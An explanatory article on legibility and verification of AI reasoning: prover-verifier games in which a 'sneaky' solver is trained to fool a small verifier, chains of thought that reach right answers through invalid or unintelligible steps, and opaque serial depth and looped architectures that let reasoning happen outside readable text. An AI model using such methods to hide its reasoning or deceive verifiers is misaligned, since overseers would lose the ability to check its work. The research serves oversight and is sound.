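# Which tasks need reasoning too compressed for weak verifiers to follow

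## What does it mean for a weak verifier to follow a solution?

People often have to judge solutions they could not have found, as when a referee reads a proof by a better mathematician or a programmer reviews code written by a language model. As AI systems get better at mathematics, programming and science, people, smaller models and simple checking programs more often have to judge the work of a stronger solver. They can do this as long as they can follow the steps. But strong solvers skip steps that look obvious to them and use concepts the verifier may not know, and writing everything out can make a solution much longer or somewhat less accurate. AI safety researchers, who expect people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, study this problem under the name "legibility".

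A *solver* (many papers say "prover") is the stronger party, which produces an answer and, on request, a solution that leads to it. A *weak verifier* is a person, small model or simple program that has to judge a solution it could not have produced. The verifier *follows* a solution when it checks each step using its own knowledge, in the time it has. An *outcome check* tests the answer without looking at the steps, for example by measuring in a laboratory whether a proposed drug binds to its target. A *certificate* is a short piece of evidence that makes an answer easy to check, even if the answer was hard to find. *Compressed reasoning* omits steps the verifier needs, or states them in concepts the verifier lacks.

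A verifier that accepts an answer may be in any of three positions, which are often confused. It may have tested the answer without knowing how anyone arrived at it. It may have checked that each step follows from earlier ones, yet still be unable to say what made the argument work. Or it may understand why the answer holds, well enough to predict what happens when the problem changes a little.

### Two four-digit numbers

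To test whether 8,051 is prime, a solver with no better method divides it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, until the twenty-third prime, 83, divides it evenly. A verifier given the certificate 8,051 = 83 × 97 can skip that search and confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is not prime.

No single multiplication can show that 8,053 is prime. The schoolbook proof argues that if 8,053 were a product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be at most √8,053, about 89.7, so some prime no larger than 89 would divide 8,053. There are 24 primes up to 89. A verifier has followed the proof if they accept this argument, divide 8,053 by each of those primes, and get a remainder every time.

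A one-line certificate also exists, consisting of the number 2 and the factorisation 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The verifier raises 2 to the power 8,052, takes the remainder on division by 8,053, and gets 1. It then repeats the calculation with the exponents 8,052/2, 8,052/3, 8,052/11 and 8,052/61, and gets 8,052, 3,497, 2,180 and 6,694. Since none of these is 1, 8,052 is the smallest positive exponent that gives 1. The powers of 2 therefore leave 8,052 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with 8,053. These remainders are all the numbers from 1 to 8,052, so 8,053 must be prime.

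For 8,053, the five powers take about as much arithmetic as the 24 divisions. For a fifty-digit number, trial division would take more than 10²² divisions, while each power would take at most a few hundred multiplications. The solver must first factor the number minus one, however, which can be hard. Using the powers also requires more knowledge, because a pupil who computes all five correctly but doesn't know the theorem behind them learns nothing about whether 8,053 is prime.

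"Too compressed" therefore always refers to a stated verifier with a stated vocabulary and budget. The vocabulary is whatever the verifier may use without proof, and the budget is the time or number of steps available to it. Suppose the solver writes only "8,051 = 90² − 7²". Anyone who remembers that a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b) can see at once that 8,051 is 83 × 97. For a pupil who can multiply but has not met the identity, the same line leaves out the key step. The budget matters too, because a pupil who can do 24 divisions in half an hour can't do them in half a minute.

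A useful measure is the *length ratio*, the length of the shortest solution the verifier can follow divided by the length the solver itself needs. For the fifty-digit prime, this ratio is impractically large if the pupil can use only trial division. It is much smaller if the pupil is willing to learn, because the shortest solution is then a few pages of number theory followed by the certificate. After that, the pupil needs only a certificate for the next prime.

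### Completeness and soundness

A verifier can fail by turning away a right solution or by letting in a wrong one. Computer scientists call a checking procedure complete if it accepts right solutions and sound if it rejects wrong ones, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the two terms to language models. Let $x$ be a problem and $\pi(x)$ the solution that the solver $\pi$ gives. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the solution $z$ ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Then:

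- Completeness: for every problem $x$, $c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$. The solver is right and the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: for every solver $\pi'$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ and every problem $x$, if $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ then $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$. No solver in the family, even one that sets out to deceive, gets a wrong answer past the verifier.

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A verifier can meet the condition for completeness whenever the solver is right by accepting everything, or be sound by rejecting everything. Soundness is usually harder to secure. For example, a solver might claim that 8,051 is prime and list correct non-zero remainders for division by each of the 22 primes from 2 to 79. A verifier that checks every line but doesn't know that the list has to reach 89 will accept the false conclusion.

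The family $\mathcal{H}$ also matters. Kirchner and colleagues restricted it to models of the same kind as the honest solver because they wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a given size and training. They did not expect neural networks to be perfect, so in their experiments they looked for a solver that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of its right solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones under a limited set of attacks. A solution is *legible* in this sense if a specified verifier accepts it when it is right and rejects similar wrong ones.

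The function $c$ depends only on the final answer. A calculator that recomputed every answer would satisfy both conditions without reading the solution. The conditions therefore describe when a verifier can trust an answer, which requires less than following the solution. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their definition might not capture everything people want from legibility. They also distinguished legibility from explainability, which concerns how the solver actually reasoned, whether well or badly.

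### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of $n$ numbers into another list of $n$ numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, computed from its partial derivatives, is non-zero at a point exactly when one can undo the map near that point. Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere can always be undone everywhere by another polynomial map. Several mathematicians thought they had proved that it can, but Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that each claimed proof, including those by Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, contained subtle errors.

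On July 19, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote it out two days later. In the letters $x, y, z$ it is

$$F(x,y,z)=\big((1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).$$

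The check has two parts. The first is a routine calculation showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The second is to substitute different points and see that they go to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) we have $xy = -3/2$, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes there, so the map has no inverse. The formula is a certificate in the same sense as 83 × 97, so a reader can check the answer to a question that had been open for 87 years without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the model.

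Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" of something that looks like "a massive miracle". A degree-seven map in three variables could have a determinant of degree 18, with 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and here all of them are zero. Three generic polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. A brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a formula, and checking the formula gives no hint of how it was found.

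Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and it was unclear to him how anyone had found the example. By September, his paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) showed how to derive it. He started from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can factor. He then fixed the simplest plausible component that does factor, $x + x^2y + x^3z = x(1 + xy + x^2z)$, made the other two linear in $z$, and solved for the rest, making the simplest choice at each step. The result is Alpöge's map up to a rescaling of the coordinates. Van den Essen had already seen the answer, so his reconstruction need not resemble the path that the model took.

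Why the map exists is a separate question, which many people worked on. The central idea, as Tao presents it, is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so it splits into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, and three different inputs give the same output. If the two parts share no root, it stays clear which root belongs to which part when the cubic changes slightly, so one can undo the multiplication near that input. This explains how a map can be reversible near every point and still send three points to one. It remains to show that a suitable three-dimensional slice of these pairs is ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates. Tao verified this by calculation but said he had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective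 line*, then proved a general criterion that implies this without using coordinates.

In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) used the geometry to build counterexamples in every dimension above two, with arbitrarily many points sharing an image. A verifier who had only checked Alpöge's formula could not have predicted this. The formula also does not settle Keller's original two-dimensional case, which was still open in October 2026 according to *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026).

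### Where machine solutions come from, and what can check them

Language models usually work through a problem in text, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can reach the right answer through invalid steps, and then a verifier has no valid solution to follow. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. On problems like those in training, right answers and valid steps nearly always went together. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid steps, and more than half of those invalid solutions had flawless grammar and arithmetic. In one of the paper's illustrations, a line should add the number of salivary glands in a manatee but instead adds the number of manatees in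 a marsh. Both numbers are 21, so the sum is still right. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentage is weak evidence about large ones.

Developers then often improve a model by *reinforcement learning on right answers*. The model attempts many problems, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. This reward does not favour steps that a weaker reader can follow. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way on school mathematics, its solutions became hard for people under time pressure to judge. Keeping the solutions legible lowered accuracy somewhat, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that, at the extreme, a model would write down only what it cannot work out internally.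 A chain of thought that reads "the answer is 5" is as concise as possible and shows no work. The paper measures legibility to a particular weaker model by giving that model longer and longer portions of the text and recording how often it reaches the right answer.

A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The idea goes back to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows by a fixed rule from earlier statements (restated in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov, 2026). Checking such a list requires no insight, so a simple program can do it even when the evidence is a whole argument rather than a short certificate. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) uses Isabelle to confirm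 that the counterexample has Jacobian determinant −2, sends three points to the same image and has no polynomial inverse. Isabelle checks the steps from the definitions to the conclusion, but a person still has to read the definitions and decide whether "polynomial inverse" in the formal text means what Keller meant by it.

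## How much accuracy does a legible solution cost?

Most solutions that language models write are in ordinary prose, which a proof assistant cannot check. A developer can train the solver to write prose that a weak verifier can follow, but the solver may become less accurate. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues first measured it on grade-school mathematics, by comparing such a solver with one trained only to get the right answer. They trained their legible solver both to inform the verifier and to fool it.

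### Training a solver against a small verifier

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a game between a powerful, untrusted solver and a limited, trusted verifier. The solver argues for a particular answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so its messages help the verifier only as far as the verifier can check them.

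Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, turned the game into a way of training language models. They took a large and a small model from the GPT-4 family and a set of word problems with known answers, and gave half of the problems to each model. The solver is a single model that plays a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions that the solver wrote in earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
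2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. It restarts from the same initial state every round, so only its examples change.
3. The solver, also restarted, practises on its own problems. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The round ends when the sneaky solver's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful solver's right ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's examples for the next round.

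The same trick therefore rarely fools the verifier for long. In the first round, the verifier gave a high score to a text that discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating how many glasses Alex has left. By round three, the errors were much smaller. One solution about painting an apartment is correct except that it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so Tom and Jerry buy four gallons of paint instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

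Kirchner and colleagues also studied an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a rule and the solver then looks for the best way to exploit it. They proved that if the solver can be any function from problems to solutions, the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Real models do not satisfy these assumptions, and nothing guarantees that training will find such an outcome.

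The details of the reward turned out to matter. Let $v'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for that batch of solutions to the problem. The version that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } v'\le 0,\\ v' & \text{if } v'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role},\\ -v' & \text{if } v'>0 \text{ and it does not.}\end{cases}$$

This reward puts persuasion ahead of correctness. A helpful solver that writes a right solution with a below-average score gets −1, while a wrong solution with $v' = 0.2$ loses it only 0.2. This may explain some of the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

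### Sixty per cent against eighty

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the solver only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training the text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The researchers also asked 75 paid judges whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator, scratch paper or internet. The judges could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions written before this training. With solutions written after it, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors, especially on questions that the solver itself often got wrong.

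With prover-verifier training, by contrast, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful solver's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the ones from before training. This surprised Kirchner and colleagues, because only a small model had scored the solutions during training. The helpful solver also got more problems right than it had at the start, but fewer than the solver trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the other. According to OpenAI, the helpful solver's accuracy improved half as much as the other's, which would put the starting accuracy near 40%.

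The 20-point loss in accuracy comes from one training method on one fairly easy set of problems, and Kirchner and colleagues thought it might be too pessimistic an estimate. Their solver had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. The helpful solver also shared its weights with the sneaky solver, which may be why it lost accuracy towards the end of each round. The size of the loss also depends on which version of the solver trained for right answers is used for comparison. An earlier version would have been less accurate but easier to read, and the researchers knew of no principled way to decide when to stop training. The human results also depend on the 45-second time limit.

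### How small can the verifier be?

Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak solvers whose solutions were hard to read. Asked how old Shawna's father is, one solver repeatedly wrote that it would define some "useful concepts", then answered that he paid 385 dollars.

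A verifier as large as the solver also failed. The solver became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, while a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. But they tuned the training for only one verifier size, so better settings might fix either problem.

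Between these extremes, larger verifiers resisted attack better. The researchers trained new solvers solely to fool each verifier. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the solver's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four. These ratios come from one model family on one kind of problem, so they don't establish how far a solver can surpass a human reader.

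### Letting one model solve and another explain

To avoid losing accuracy, Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem without having to be legible and a second model turn its working into a legible solution. Some reasoning models already did something similar within a single response. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found that these models wrote partly nonsensical working and then a coherent final answer.

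Kim and Lee tested the idea with a separate solver and translator. They trained the solver, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only for right answers and then left it unchanged. The translator started from the same base model, read the problem and the solver's working, and wrote a new solution. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The translator played two roles. As a faithful translator, it had to end with the solver's answer, and training rewarded it for being convincing when that answer was right and penalized it for this when the answer was wrong. As a sneaky translator, it saw the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

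On 1,024 test problems, the base model got 9.6% right, the trained solver got 57.0%, and the translator got 56.9%, one problem fewer than the solver. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a method close to the older one got 22.3%.

The near-perfect match could come from copying alone, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. Copying the answer preserves accuracy even if the text above it is useless. The experiment therefore shows that an extra translation step need not change the answers, but not whether the translations are legible. No person judged them, though Kim and Lee observed that they generally became shorter and more structured over the eight rounds.

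One of their examples suggests that a shorter solution can be harder to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 + 126 = 168, and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, it calculated 126 and wrote "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator, after the same training, also calculated 126 but wrote "Answer: 126 books". Both solutions show the same calculation, so a verifier has to do the addition itself to tell which answer is right. That addition is easy, but in a harder problem the verifier might not be able to do the missing step.

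The 22.3% is also a poor point of comparison. The model trained by the older method had to write its legible solution without working through the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be a main cause of its low score. They also stopped its training at round four, when the sneaky version could no longer match the helpful version's scores. A fairer test would give both models the same amount of reasoning before they write, and have people judge the solutions from both.

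With a separate translator, a tax would also appear in how often the verifier accepts right solutions, rather than in the solver's accuracy. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee count the solver's accuracy separately from the completeness condition, which requires only that the verifier accept whenever the answer is right. Suppose the solver is right on 57% of problems, but the verifier can follow only four out of five of the right solutions after translation. A user who relies only on accepted solutions then gets a right answer to about 46% of problems, 11 points below the solver's accuracy. To show that translation removes the tax, an experiment would have to measure how often the verifier accepts right solutions and rejects wrong ones, as well as how often the answers match.

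### The same answer by different steps

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They also tell the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer. A solver might find that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by trying one prime after another. A translator that sees the two factors could write 8,051 = 90² − 7², which is correct and easy to check but describes a calculation the solver never made.

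In mathematics this usually does no harm, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter how anyone found it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) build on this point in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They grant that an explanation need not describe how the model produced its answer, and ask when a user can accept a claim by checking the explanation's content. But a translation written afterwards, however clear, is weak evidence when the verifier wants to know about the solver itself, for example whether it used a shortcut that will fail on the next problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility from how the model actually reasoned, as Kirchner and colleagues do.

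Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. To test whether a model used its written reasoning, they cut the text short at many points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. To test whether the text was enough for a reader, they removed the answer and gave the rest to a second model, with and without the original question. The text passed if the second model gave the same answer both times. This test is lenient because a text can pass without containing every step.

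Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to give right answers on 40 reasoning tasks. After training, the model relied less on its written reasoning on 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for a reader on 17. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning had probably contributed little. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both, with no clear loss of accuracy.

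### Harder problems

A solver can also be trained to write solutions that a smaller model can finish. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut a seven-billion-parameter solver's solutions at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. They gave the first part to a three-billion-parameter model and rewarded the solver if the smaller model reached the right answer from there. They trained the solver on 3,000 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of test problems. The two hardest sets come from the AMC and AIME competitions.

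| Test problems | Before training | Rewarded for right answers | Also rewarded when the smaller model could finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |

Here the extra demand raised accuracy on all four sets, which is good evidence that legibility can improve without lowering accuracy. But the experiment didn't include a sneaky solver. A partial solution can help a smaller model finish a problem even if it doesn't make errors easy for that model to notice, so the result is stronger evidence about completeness than about soundness.

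Other requirements on how a model writes have reduced accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which makes it more readable. The model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that requiring answers in formats such as JSON or LaTeX, which need not make any step easier to follow, substantially worsened the reasoning of open-weight models.

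The results are mixed on still harder questions. Zhang and colleagues had one model defend its answers to graduate-level science questions and to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while a second model challenged them. The second model rejected most of the deliberately wrong defences. But the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and pairs of models. All the readers in these follow-up experiments were models, so the evidence that this kind of training helps people still comes from grade-school problems.

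Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 existing models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked second to last in usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, ranked first in usefulness and among the top four in accuracy, at 70%, so a model can do well on both. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may exist only because developers have not trained for both.

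In mathematics, small models also reported fewer nonexistent errors when they judged the solvers whose reasoning was more useful. For the science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for text length. A small model can redo a line of arithmetic, but it can't check a chemistry fact it never learned, even if the solver writes out the step more fully.

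## When must a language model write its steps down?

All the training methods above shape the text that the solver writes. But a model also does some of its work internally, in numbers that no verifier can read, and those steps don't appear in the text. How much it can work out without writing depends on the network's design.

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all of these models are transformers, which send every token through the same stack of layers. Within a layer, the model does many multiplications in parallel and can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. After the top layer, the model chooses one new token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass. A result from a high layer can therefore reach a lower layer only as a written token.

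This suits work that many helpers could share. To add 1,024 numbers, 512 helpers can each add a pair, 256 can add those results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Now suppose the task is to square a number, add one, take the remainder after dividing by a fixed fifty-digit prime, and repeat this 1,024 times. Each round needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows how extra helpers could save many rounds. A model with too few layers for all the rounds has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it.

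Some tasks that seem to require many steps in sequence can be done in a few parallel rounds. Suppose someone makes 1,024 swaps among eight cups. Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, and so do two successive rearrangements, so helpers who repeatedly combine them in pairs can find the final order in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can track such changes through arbitrarily long inputs, and decide whether a path connects two points in an arbitrarily large network, if its number of layers grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard conjectures, a fixed number of layers is not enough for either task. Other problems, such as planning a series of actions whose results are partly random, probably have no such shortcut.

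### The longest unread path

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. They break the model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark the points that a person could read. For an ordinary transformer, these are the input and output tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. Since the same function can have many such breakdowns, or circuits, the definition takes the shallowest:

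$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\text{length}(P).$$

Here $f$ is the function computed between readable points, $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. Without the size limit, any function would count as shallow, because a circuit could look up the output in a table of every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers count the depth of a circuit they know, which gives an upper bound on the function's depth.

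A small network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 operation) and replaces negatives (1), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies its inputs by weights (1), adds four products in pairs (2) and replaces negatives (1), which makes 4.
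- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because each of the two sums takes one more round. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13. In large models too, extra width adds a lot of computation but little depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand upper bounds on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The bound is 4,490 for the model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so 27 times as many parameters makes the bound only 2.6 times as large. The length of the text matters even less. The bound for the largest model is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so a text 128 times as long adds only 140 operations. These operations are not steps of reasoning in the ordinary sense, because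 most are rounds of adding up long lists, and a model may need several layers to do what a person would write as one line.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points one marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested judging a point by whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears there, or by whether training pushed that content to resemble human writing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second test into a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training a model. A token counts as readable only if the model first learned it from material people can understand, such as prose, code or images. Under this rule, the developer also must not add symbols that have no human meaning, or train the model to use existing ones as a code for its internal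 states.

They also fixed the details of the circuit. Each operation may be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and there may be at most $10^{26}$ operations. For a standard transformer this gives

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width and $S$ the number of tokens in the text. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width would add 240, while doubling the number of layers would add another 4,920.

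Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses a component that carries an internal state from token to token, which they found somewhat concerning. They attributed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition of depth, because it comes from long sequences of operations that do very little computing.

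Developers have mostly added serial work by letting models write more. The alternative is *latent reasoning*, in which the model carries intermediate results forward as internal numbers. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) argues for one version, which runs the same layers several times, because it adds computation without lengthening the text or using more memory, and because internal numbers can hold more information than a word. The table applies Sheffield and colleagues' rules to the 60-layer model above.

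| How the model reasons | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Writes a chain of thought of any length | 4,920 |
| Runs the whole stack four times for each token (a "looped" transformer) | 19,680 |
| Feeds its internal state back in for 1,000 steps, as in Meta's COCONUT | 4.9 million |
| Writes 1,000 invented symbols with no human meaning | 4.9 million |

By design, the rule doesn't account for how later training changes the text. If ordinary reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. Low depth therefore limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but it doesn't guarantee that a verifier can read what the model writes.

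### What OpenAI has said about Astra

The question became practical in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses recurrent depth, which means it runs some of its layers more than once. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the method saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

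That ratio is relative to a model whose depth OpenAI has not published. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, since open models hardly deepened in that period. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors without contradicting Pachocki.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Astra makes three or four passes per token. The larger concern it raises is that a developer can increase the number of passes far more easily than it can train a deeper network. Huginn, a research model, was trained with up to 32 passes and could then use 64. Later looped models have used fewer, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest. This may mean that a high number of passes isn't worth the extra computation. Raschka, in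 *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, adds that looping does not itself suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write less, but making the model bigger does too.

Pachocki's statement also doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or for a whole response. The difference could matter because, as Baert describes in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth…*, some looped designs save memory by letting the early passes on one token read results from the late passes on earlier tokens. A chain of computation that doesn't appear in the text can then continue from token to token, growing longer as the text does, and the visible words could be filler. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way.

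### What models can do without writing

Depth only sets an upper limit, so researchers have also tested how much models can do when they must answer immediately. Baert gave models a list of instructions such as "b = b − d" and "d = a + 1", each using earlier results, and asked only for the final value of one variable. Before its success rate fell to 50%, Astra could handle about four times as many instructions as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about seven times as many as GPT-4. Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result with statistical tricks instead of doing every step. All the models did worse on versions designed to block those tricks, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

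In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Subramani used questions that link several facts. To answer one of them, a model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered this correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Astra's accuracy fell to 62% when the Danube was also described as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when Ulm in turn was described as Albert Einstein's birth city. Subramani puts the limit at four or five linked facts for Astra and two or three for Sol. The 24 questions were chosen informally, but Subramani made up many of them for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers.

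A depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's does not by itself explain a sevenfold gain. Most likely, earlier models used little of their depth. Even the smallest Gemma model has a bound of 4,490 operations, which seems ample for more than three lookups. How much of its depth a model uses depends on its training and on which layers store its facts. Subramani suggests that looping may help because each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact from the early layers. If so, two models of equal depth could differ greatly in how much they need to write.

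A broader measure is the *time horizon without written reasoning*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately. For GPT-5.5, released before Sol, the estimate was 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under one minute to 62 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ran Astra on the same collection of tests, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks for a good estimate. A direct calculation gives two and a half hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, gives 19 minutes. Leaving out the tests on which Astra hardly ever fails gives 9 minutes. The paper estimates that the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well solve some of the imaginary tasks, and the data can't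 rule that out.

The results by task type are more informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and Astra's time horizon where the researchers could estimate it.

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 | too few failures |
| Grade-school mathematics | 84 | 97 | too few failures |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
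| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 | 6 minutes |
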